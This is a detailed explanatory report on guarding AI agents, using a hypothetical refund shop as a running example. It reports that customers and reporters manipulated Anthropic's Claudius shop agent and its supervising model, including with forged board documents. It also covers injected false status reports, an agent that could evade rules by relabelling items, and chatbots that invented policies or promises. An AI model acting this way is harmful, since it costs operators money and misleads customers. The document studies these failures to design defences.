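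Anthropic's classifiers seem to do far better, with a single serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but their job is easier in one important way. Weapons chemistry is rare in ordinary conversation, so a gate can be strict about the whole subject and inconvenience few people. A web agent's guard has to pick out one bad click among many that look the same. A model that supervises refunds has a similar problem, because a dishonest request can look exactly like an honest one.

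### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, tried something close to the refund shop. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, known as Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat.

Customers soon talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive goods and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic had trained the model to resist those requests, but not to bargain. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to please customers.

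For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It also gave Claudius better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. Anthropic reports the following changes after Cash arrived:

| Measure | Change or result |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
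| Items given away | Fell by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests for lenient treatment | Cash approved about eight for each one it refused |

The increase in refunds could have outweighed the savings from fewer discounts. A discount gives up part of the price, while Anthropic notes that the refunds and credits gave up all of it. Suppose the shop had previously granted 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, a loss of $300. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would lose $340. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual sums, so the supervisor's net effect is unknown. The company says the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash.

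The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes steady weekly profits from October 2025. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures. Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, and its stock records always showed what the shop had paid. But the models, tools and instructions all changed during the experiment, and staff grew tired of pressing for deals, so nobody can confidently separate the effects.

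The two agents also missed the same problems. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months ahead, both were ready to sign until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another time, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a vote had gone a certain way. Claudius then announced that an employee was the new chief executive, and the people running the project had to reinstate Cash.

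### The Wall Street Journal trial

Anthropic then let outsiders test Claudius, and Joanna Stern's account for the Wall Street Journal, republished by To Vima, covers three weeks in the newspaper's office from mid-November 2025. The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 and had no supervisor. It kept to its rules while only a handful of people could write to it, but began breaking them after nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter needed more than 140 messages to get it to declare everything free for a day. Another cited a made-up company rule, and Claudius dropped all prices to zero. It also approved buying a games console and a live fish, gave both away, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

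The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Cash, arrived after a week. For a while it turned down requests for lower prices. Then a reporter produced forged company documents stating that a board had suspended Cash's power to approve spending and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius accepted the documents and told Cash. After the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted them too, and everything was free again.

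Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that the agent may have lost track of its goals as its conversation history filled up. Anthropic also says the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. Both may have contributed, but a model with an empty history and full safeguards would still have had no way to check who sat on the board. Cash received the claim from the agent it was meant to supervise. Code that took the names of authorised people from a register could have refused any price below cost unless they approved it, without reading the documents.

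### Do agents and supervisors fail together?

A customer's chance of success is the chance of persuading the agent multiplied by the chance that the supervisor then approves the request. If each is 10%, 1% of attempts succeed. But the supervisor judges only stories that have already convinced the agent. If those stories nearly always convince the supervisor too, the second check adds almost no protection.

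Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which made sense because both ran on the same model. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) similarly says that a weakness in one model can affect every agent a company has built on it at once. But Claudius and Cash also shared information and spent long nights chatting to each other. Anthropic reports no trial with a supervisor from another developer, so we can't tell from Project Vend how much the common model mattered.

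Anthropic's classifiers suggest that a copy of a model can catch many of the original's mistakes when it is trained on one narrow question and doesn't chat with the agent. Sharma and colleagues built their prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it was guarding. In a sample of attacks from the prize programme, about 14% succeeded against the model alone and 0.5% succeeded with both classifiers in place. Part of the difference arose because the prototype was extremely strict and also refused a lot of harmless traffic.

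Two gates also seem to work better together if they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, which reads the guarded model's own activations, shared fewer errors with the separate classifier than two separate classifiers shared with each other. Combining the probe and the classifier also worked better than using either alone.

Buying the supervisor from another developer may still be worthwhile, but it is not a complete solution. Zhang and colleagues found that deceptive pages tuned against one agent also worked on others unchanged.

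*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) favours checks against a compact record for matters such as budgets and authorisation limits. It recommends broad review by a model only if the aim is a matter of judgement, the agent's proposals are rarely right, and the reviewer has proved good at improving choices that already comply with the rules. In the refund shop, a supervising model could decide whether a customer deserves a small goodwill payment, while code limits the amount. The paper suggests a similar mixture but doesn't test it.

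### A panel of five models

The developer of Constitutional Capability Governance, the gate that tracks accumulated state, goes further and puts a panel of models in front of it. *Five Safe Actions Can Create a Forbidden World* describes how the panel handles a proposed action:

1. A proposer puts the case for the action.
2. Two opponents argue against it. In the stronger version, one of them has to come from a different AI company.
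3. A judge weighs the arguments without knowing which role or company produced them.
4. An auditor, who does know, checks that the panel followed the procedure.
5. Ordinary code checks the resulting state against the constitution. If both the panel's procedure and the rules are satisfied, the code issues a permit for that exact action, which works only once.
6. A credential broker carries out the action.

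Even if a clever argument persuades the panel, the panel can't authorise anything that the code forbids. Cash had no such limit, and its approval was enough to let a refund through. The design's weaker version allows all five models to come from one company, and the developer acknowledges that five such models don't amount to five independent institutions. In the stronger version, the gate refuses the action if the outside opponent is missing.

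The developer tested the panel on small sandbox tasks, separately from the 24-run pilot. Some runs included models from other companies (Grok and Gemini). In one high-risk case, the auditor found nothing wrong with the procedure, but objections about the evidence remained open and the code did not issue a permit. These trials show that the parts work together, but they include no comparison with a single judge and no count of how often the panel caught a bad proposal or blocked a good one. There is therefore no evidence yet that the additional models are worth using.

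## Human approval and the power to change the rules

The refund shop can leave a decision to a person when its rules can't settle the case. Suppose a customer wants £340 back for a coffee machine that arrived with a cracked casing. Refunds above £200 need staff approval, so the agent sends the request to an employee, who can look at the customer's photo and decide. This helps only if the employee reads the request before approving it and the approval covers only that refund. The safeguard also depends on who can change the £200 limit.

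### What an approval has to fix

If the request just asks whether to refund this customer, the employee is approving whatever the agent does next. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, proposes a token, a record that software can check and the agent can't forge, which ties an approval to seven details. In the shop they might look like this:

| Detail | Value in the shop | What could go wrong without it |
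|---|---|---|
| Approver | The employee, from her staff login | A customer could claim that staff had agreed |
| Agent | The refund agent | Another agent could use the approval |
| Session | This customer's conversation | The approval could carry over to the next customer |
| Tool | Issue a refund | The agent could use a different tool |
| Arguments | The order number, £340, the card used to pay | The agent could change the sum or the recipient |
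| Scope | This refund only | The approval could cover every similar refund |
| Expiry | Ten minutes from now | The agent could use the approval after the facts had changed |

Before issuing a refund, code compares the refund call with the token and requires a new approval if anything differs. The shop should also make each approval work only once, because otherwise the agent could repeat the call within the ten minutes.

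Reusing one approval for many actions is weaker because the employee has looked at only one of them. She based her decision about the coffee machine on a photo, and the next customer may not have one. NVIDIA therefore wants a fresh approval every time an agent needs to cross one of its sandbox's limits. The problem is worse with code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises anything the script contains.

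Wang tested the token on approvals in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using harmless tasks and no attacker. The token stopped every case where an approval carried over to another agent or, in a situation Wang constructed, to another session. It made almost no difference when the call matched the approval exactly but had wider effects. In one scenario, a developer approved a command that saves changes to a project, and in 9 of 20 runs the project's own settings added a file the developer hadn't meant to include. That rate doesn't show how common such mismatches are, because Wang set up the projects to produce them and tested only one product, and the paper is an unreviewed draft. The tests do show that even a precise approval covers only the call itself, so a sandbox still has to limit what the call sets off.

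### What the reviewer can see

An approval prompt can show the exact action and still leave out what makes it harmful. If the buying manager had to approve the email to her supplier, she would see the actual recipient and text, but she could not tell from them that the link leads to her price file.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four ways of presenting such requests. Each of the 80 volunteers saw one kind of prompt and made 12 decisions. In half of the decisions, the agent proposed an action the user had forbidden.

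| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

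The last kind of prompt might state that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to judge whether this broke the user's instructions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it better could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a drop of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 4. When a violation depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with each of the two fullest prompts.

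Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions, and they saw far more such actions than most employees would. At the volunteers' speeds, reviewing 100 requests a day would take 27 minutes with short descriptions and 55 minutes with the consequences spelled out. A firm can expect careful review only if it asks for approval less often.

A statement of consequences can also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues built theirs from a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account, which may repeat a customer's false claims. In a separate test, their software detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), so a reviewer would not have been warned about some of the other 13. When the same software blocked actions without asking anyone, forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one model, and completed ordinary tasks fell from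 104 to 100. The researchers suggest reserving human review for cases where the record is incomplete.

### How approval becomes a habit

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely. However, they may reject a plan because it is a poor solution, not because it is dangerous.

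Anthropic therefore ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue contributed, but most testers missed the danger even early in a session.

Anthropic published the study to support replacing most approval prompts with a model gate, called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk, so developers on real projects may be more careful. But even if those developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

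Data from real projects suggest a similar decline in attention. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

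Many people avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports examined involved automatic approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), choosing "always allow" silently widens what the agent may do.

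A history of approvals is also poor evidence of what someone wants. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may be tired of the prompts. Model gates can misread consent too. In an early test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate detected the danger but treated a vague instruction or an earlier approval as permission.

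### Limits on repeated requests

An attacker who controls an agent can also keep asking. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this with a model that obeys every injected instruction and a reviewer who has to approve dangerous actions. They didn't measure how real reviewers behave. They assumed that the reviewer catches a forbidden request with probability

0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

Here L, the average number of approval requests per ordinary task, represents fatigue, and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests. When L is 0.6, about its value in the simulation, the reviewer catches 74% of first requests but only 36% after ten earlier attempts or requests.

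With no rule-based gate behind the reviewer, a severe action got through in 92.6% to 100% of runs, depending on how quickly the reviewer tired. The 92.6% is for a reviewer who never tires and catches 90% of forbidden requests. Even this reviewer will probably miss one eventually, because if 25 independent requests each have a 10% chance of getting through, there is a 93% chance that at least one will.

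A fixed limit reduced the risk. Once a run had used up its requests, code refused any further ones without asking the reviewer.

| Requests allowed per run | Runs with a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

A limit of two requests barely affects ordinary work and prevents many of the severe actions, but a limit of eight is nearly useless. In practice, the shop would have to count requests per customer, not per conversation. An attacker could also use up the allowance to stop the agent from asking about a legitimate refund.

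The exact percentages are based on a reviewer who is probably better at catching dangerous requests than real reviewers are. If employees caught only 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, 86% of attackers would succeed on their first request, and no request limit above zero would stop those attackers.

Human review worked better behind a strong gate. The strictest rule-based gate already blocked every severe forbidden action, so asking a person to approve severe actions added nothing. Asking about less serious actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on the study's ten-point scale, and required about 0.57 approvals per ordinary task. These results rest on the same assumed reviewer, but they suggest using people mainly for questions the rules can't settle.

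Claude Code's auto mode uses a limit for a similar reason. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process. This prevents endless retries, though the user may still approve the wrong thing.

### Who may change the rules

A customer whose request is blocked by the gate may try to persuade someone who can change it. He could convince a manager to raise the £200 limit, or send forged instructions from the owner, much as a reporter used forged board documents to overcome the newsroom shop's supervisor. If the agent can edit the gate's settings, he only has to persuade the agent.

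Lee and Lee propose that an agent should be subject to rules but never be their author. By this they mean that it may draft a rule but can't put it into force. Their process for changing a rule works as follows:

1. The agent submits its draft as a list of changes to the current rules.
2. Code flags any change that might loosen them.
3. Two people review a flagged draft, and one reviews any other.
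4. A separate service, which no agent can contact, issues an approval for that exact draft. The approval works once and soon expires.
5. The publishing system rejects the draft if anyone has altered it since.

The agent therefore can't publish a rule, but it can still write one that misleads the reviewers. Lee and Lee tested their flagging on 90 edits to a data-sharing agreement. For each edit, they compared the decisions on 344,512 possible requests before and after. Six edits changed only the label on a data field, for example from an identity to a public fact. All six let agents obtain data that the agreement had protected, but a check of the rules alone flagged none of them because the rules' wording hadn't changed.

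The refund shop could have the same gap. Suppose its gate refuses refunds on items marked "final sale", and the agent can edit the product catalogue. The agent could remove the mark and then issue the refund without changing the rule. The shop has to protect the labels its rules depend on as carefully as the rules themselves.

The results also depended on the definition of "loosening". Under a narrow definition, Lee and Lee's check missed 33 of the 69 text changes that had a real effect. Under a broader one, it missed none but also flagged all 15 changes that had no effect. Lee and Lee wrote the edits themselves and didn't test whether reviewers would reject a flagged one. If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6% of bad changes, about 75% would still get through. People may well read a rare rule change more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of the day, but requiring a second signature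 doesn't guarantee that they will.

Ordinary users need limits as well, because they often write the rules for their own agents. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it ignores any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, and its model gate has a default rule against the agent changing its own permission settings. NVIDIA recommends some company-wide prohibitions that no user can override, even by approving the action. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model.

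### Exceptions and urgent corrections

When the shop extends its returns period to 60 days for Christmas, a few safeguards can keep the change from becoming an opening for fraud:

- The manager who proposes the change can't approve it. A colleague who doesn't deal with customers does that, so a persuasive customer would have to reach both of them.
- Both log in to the rule system with their own accounts. An email from the owner isn't enough, since anyone might have forged it.
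- The new rule takes effect the next morning, which gives other staff time to notice a mistake.
- The system keeps every version of the rules and records which one allowed each refund. If something goes wrong, staff can find the affected refunds and restore the previous version.
- The exception ends automatically on 31 January, even if everyone at the shop has forgotten about it.

These safeguards also slow down corrections. If a courier's system starts recording the wrong delivery dates on a Saturday, the gate may refuse valid refunds until two people are available to approve a fix. If the error makes old orders look new, the shop loses money on invalid refunds while it waits.

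A company can make its rules quicker to tighten than to loosen. For example, one authorised employee could stop refunds at once, while raising a limit would still need two people and a delay. Progent treats changes to an agent's policy similarly. An employee could also approve one urgent refund through the exact, single-use process, without changing the rule for everybody.

This approach has weaknesses too. Someone might trick an employee into stopping all refunds, so an emergency stop should also expire unless a second person confirms it. It can also be hard to tell which changes tighten the rules, because the same label may appear in both a permission and a prohibition. Lee and Lee therefore send every label change to two reviewers. In an earlier test, this meant reviewing all 30 harmless changes that made a label stricter.

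Review also takes staff. In Lee and Lee's simulations of a shared data network, a central team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 organisations, depending on how often the organisations proposed changes. If there are too few approvers, the queue grows and they come under pressure to approve drafts without reading them.

An emergency stop also has to reach the gate quickly. Lee and Lee measured this by withdrawing an agent's permission while it was making requests. Software that checked for withdrawals before every action refused the next request within 34 milliseconds. When the software reused the result of each check for five seconds, it allowed 99 more requests. A version that checked the agreement but not the separate list of withdrawals still allowed requests after 30 seconds. Checking every time added about 20 milliseconds per tool call, or about a second over a 50-step task, which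 a customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice.

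## Harm done through permitted actions

Even if the refund shop's gate checks every refund, no customer can change its rules, and staff read what they approve, a customer can still cause losses through actions the rules allow. The agent can also cause harm without a customer prompting it. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge this limit in their own design, since someone with permission to send email can send harmful email. They are optimistic that alignment, meaning training that shapes what a model tries to do, can reduce such harm, but they reject it as a way to enforce permissions.

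### False content in a permitted report

In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests with real models, the only attacks that got past the strictest gate produced false status reports. The attacker wanted the agent to describe pressure readings as normal, and the gate could not check whether that description was true.

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more checks on a call's arguments can't remove this kind of harm, and they include a phishing link in a permitted email as an example. Their conclusion seems too strong for links, because code can reject any link that leads outside the shop's own website, but it is right for most false sentences.

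The paper describes the remaining harm as low, but its scale rates only the tool, so writing a file scores 3 out of 10 whatever the file contains. An engineer who trusts a false pressure report might leave dangerous equipment running, so an organisation would have to rate how much harm its own reports could cause if they were false.

When the team combined this gate with its marking and screening of untrusted text, no false report got through in the same fixed set of attacks. But the smaller of the two agents completed 44% of ordinary tasks with the combined defences, down from 71% with the gate alone.

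One logged report contained the attacker's false phrase even though the report's own figures contradicted it. This suggests that some reports could be better defended by having code copy the readings from the instrument and decide whether to print "normal", while the model writes only the commentary.

False statements also become harder to notice as they are repeated from one document to the next. Bhattarai and Vu call this "provenance laundering", where a speculation in one document is stated as fact in a summary and then assumed in an analysis. In the refund shop, a courier might note that a customer "seems to complain a lot". If the agent's summary calls her a known fraud risk, an employee may refuse an honest claim. A link from each statement to its source would let the employee see that the fraud label began as a courier's guess.

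### False facts and a correct rule

A rule can be right and still give the wrong answer if somebody supplies a false fact. Suppose a customer's order arrived 45 days ago, but she tells the refund agent that it arrived 12 days ago. Two gates apply the same 30-day rule:

| Where the gate gets the delivery date | Age of the delivery it uses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A field that the model fills in from the conversation | 12 days | Allow |
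| The courier's record, which code looks up by order number | 45 days | Deny |

Both gates work as programmed, but the first relies on what the customer has told the model, while the second uses a date that she can't change by talking.

The shop therefore needs to know, for each condition in a rule, where the fact comes from and who can alter it. The CRAFT attacker might falsely claim that they bought travel insurance or that the airline cancelled the flight. An airline's own systems should record both facts, so code can check these claims. The attacker might also claim to be ill, which those systems probably don't show.

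A record is authoritative only if neither the customer nor the agent can rewrite it, so the agent shouldn't be able to change delivery dates. But records can be wrong, so an honest customer whose parcel went to the wrong house needs a way to reach an employee who can investigate and correct the record.

### When no record exists

No database shows whether a kettle has stopped working. The shop can sometimes create that record by asking the customer to return the kettle. A warehouse worker tests it and enters the result, and the gate reads that entry. This takes time and costs postage, which may be reasonable for a kettle but not for a cheap mug. A photo is quicker but weaker evidence, since it may be fake or show a different item.

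Another solution is a rule that doesn't depend on what the customer says about the item. If the shop accepts any return within 30 days, the gate only has to check that the item came back in time. The shop will take back some working kettles, but customers gain nothing by claiming they're broken.

For cheap items, the shop may decide to accept the customer's word. It should then limit the refund amount and keep a history of such claims, which the customer can't change by arguing. If she reports a third broken kettle in a year, code can send the claim to staff. It shouldn't refuse the claim automatically, because some honest customers are unlucky.

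### Bargaining within the agent's discretion

Suppose the agent may offer up to $20 in store credit as an apology for a late parcel. One customer argues hard over a one-day delay and receives $20. Another waits two weeks, complains politely and receives $5. The gate allows both credits because the rule sets a maximum and leaves the amount to the agent.

Once customers learn that arguing works, payments will tend to rise towards the limit. The staff who talked Anthropic's shop agent into discount codes needed no technical skill. The shop should therefore choose a limit it could afford to pay every time. It could also use a fixed scale, such as $5 for a delay of up to three days and $15 for anything longer. A fixed scale leaves customers nothing to bargain over, but it prevents the agent from doing more for someone whose birthday present arrived late.

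An agent with discretion over prices can cost its operator money even when nobody manipulates it. In 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer $27,162.79 in Canadian dollars for his used car. The customer hadn't realised that he was negotiating with software. The Drive reports that a salesperson later withdrew the offer and said the dealership would pay at most $20,000. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026), the dealership said the chatbot had confused the customer's loan balance with the purchase price. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it.

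Code that capped offers using the dealership's own valuation would have blocked this offer. An employee caught the mistake before any money moved, but the customer already had the offer, and withdrawing it brought bad publicity.

### What a spending limit guarantees

The shop can't make the agent judge every claim correctly, but it can limit what the mistakes cost. Suppose the gate allows at most $50 per refund and one refund per request, and the shop receives 200 requests a day. If every customer persuades the agent to pay the full amount, the shop loses

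200 × $50 = $10,000.

Now suppose the gate also refuses any refund that would take the day's total above $1,000. Successful persuasion can then cost at most $1,000, which is 20 refunds at the full $50. In general, with n requests, a limit of L per refund and a budget of B,

loss ≤ min(nL, B).

Each request leads to at most one payment of at most L, so n requests cost no more than nL. The gate also caps total payments at B, so the bound is the smaller of nL and B.

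| Requests in a day | Maximum loss with the $50 limit alone | With the $1,000 budget as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $500 | $500 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 200 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 2,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |

The last row matters because an attacker may control n. An attacker with a script and many accounts can multiply the requests, and then only the budget limits the loss.

These figures are worst cases. If 20 of the 200 daily requests are dishonest and a quarter of those persuade the agent to pay $50, the shop loses $250 a day. A more resistant model lowers that expected loss, but the worst case stays the same however easily the model is persuaded.

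The budget can also block payments to honest customers. Suppose the budget is $1,000 and 30 honest customers are due $25 each, or $750 in total. If 20 dishonest customers each obtain $50 first, the money runs out and the gate refuses all 30 valid claims. If the honest customers come first, they are all paid and the dishonest ones can take only the remaining $250. The budget limits the financial loss in both cases, but it doesn't make any individual decision correct.

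To reduce this harm, the gate can pass requests to staff when the budget runs out, and staff can approve valid ones from separate funds. The shop can also reserve the budget for claims that rest on the customer's word, and use other money to pay claims that its records fully support. The $1,000 then caps only the loss on claims that nobody can check. A limit per customer makes it harder for one person to use up the whole budget.

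The bound also depends on some details of the software:

- The gate has to reserve the money before it pays. If ten requests arrive together when the day's total is $950, and the gate checks each against that same total, it could approve all ten and reach $1,450.
- The budget has to cover everything of value that the agent can give away. In Project Vend, discounts fell while refunds and store credits rose, so a budget for discounts alone would have missed the increase.
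- A daily budget resets. A patient group could take $1,000 a day, or $30,000 over 30 days, unless the shop also sets a monthly limit.

### Promises and other harmful text

A limit on the refunds an agent can issue does not restrict what it writes to customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but the airline's policy ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for CA$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference between that price and the reduced fare.

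In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees, because of what its chatbot had told a customer. The shop's $50 limit on refunds would not stop its agent from promising a customer 13 times that amount.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for what the chatbot told customers, and that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Linking to the correct policy may therefore not protect a company from liability when its chatbot misstates that policy. Still, this is a minor decision, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It didn't supply the contract terms it relied on. It also didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used,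 so the case may not have involved a language model.

Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, had described the company's two managing directors as medical specialists. The company's website itself never made that claim, according to the judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The law firm HÄRTING reports that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the case as not final in June, with permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

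DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that courts in the United States had apparently not decided a similar case by then. Under a 2025 California law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself against a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation or whether the harm was foreseeable.

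The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in January 2026. An AI system had invented a university campus, insisted that it existed and promised the user 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court dismissed the user's claim for nearly 10,000 yuan. It held that an AI system can't make a binding promise by itself and that the developer hadn't authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. The user also failed to show actual harm. Neither side appealed, and the law firm Gowling WLG describes the judgment as final.

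The Canadian and Chinese decisions conflict less than they seem to. Moffatt spent money because of what Air Canada's chatbot said about the airline's fares, while the false information about a campus didn't affect the Chinese user's later decisions. The refund shop is in Air Canada's position. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that a chatbot's lack of authority may determine whether it changed a contract, but not whether a customer reasonably relied on its answer.

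No court in these cases found that the user had manipulated the chatbot into making its false statement. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. A customer who spends an hour talking the refund agent into an absurd promise would probably have a weaker claim, though the shop might still have to contest it in court.

A chatbot's text can also do damage without leading to a lawsuit. In April 2025, the support bot for the coding tool Cursor told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the bot had invented this policy and that word of it spread on Reddit and Hacker News before the company's correction reached users.

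An agent can also do harm by taking no action. The Mondaq article notes that a chatbot may receive a message invoking a legal right and fail to send it where it legally should go. If a customer writes before a deadline to dispute a charge and the refund agent only replies politely, a gate has no tool call to check.

After the gate decides, the shop can use ordinary code instead of the model to insert the most important part of the reply, a fixed statement of whether the shop will pay, how much and when. The model writes the rest, and an output classifier checks that text for further promises. The classifier will miss some, but a customer who receives a clear official statement has less reason to rely on a vague promise.

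### How much discretion to leave

Critics object that an agent limited to a fixed list of actions is too restricted to be useful. Much of an agent's value comes from handling cases nobody foresaw. Bhattarai and Vu reply that every useful deployment limits its agent somehow, and that it is better to state the limits openly than to leave the model to infer them. They argue that an organisation can add any legitimate action to the list, as long as the action doesn't permit unlimited free-form execution.

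That reply only partly answers the objection. Customers can try to persuade the agent to take any action the shop adds. A longer list therefore restores some of the agent's usefulness but also some of the harm that policy permits, and the shop still has to decide how much of that harm to accept.

The FORGE results suggest that the objection is stronger for open-ended office work than for airline customer service, where a written policy settles most requests. A shop that handles refunds is more like the airline, and it could let the agent decide only the few cases its policy doesn't settle.

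A more moderate position is that agents can keep their discretion where the loss is small or reversible. The total loss has to be small, since 200 refunds of $50 a day may add up to a serious one. A loss is reversible only if someone will notice the mistake in time and can undo it without too much expense or disruption. The shop can cancel a store credit until the customer spends it. Money sent to a card is harder to recover, and nobody can unsend an email. BMW Toronto could withdraw its offer in a phone call, but ended up honouring it.

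By this standard, the shop could let its agent choose the size of a small credit, but hold larger payments for a day so that staff can cancel them, and leave prices and statements of policy to code. This is a reasonable compromise, but the legal cases can't show whether it is the right one, because they record only the failures and not the generous credits that kept customers loyal. To test whether discretion is worth the money, the shop could give some customers credits from the fixed scale and others credits chosen by the agent, then compare the cost with how many of each group buy again.
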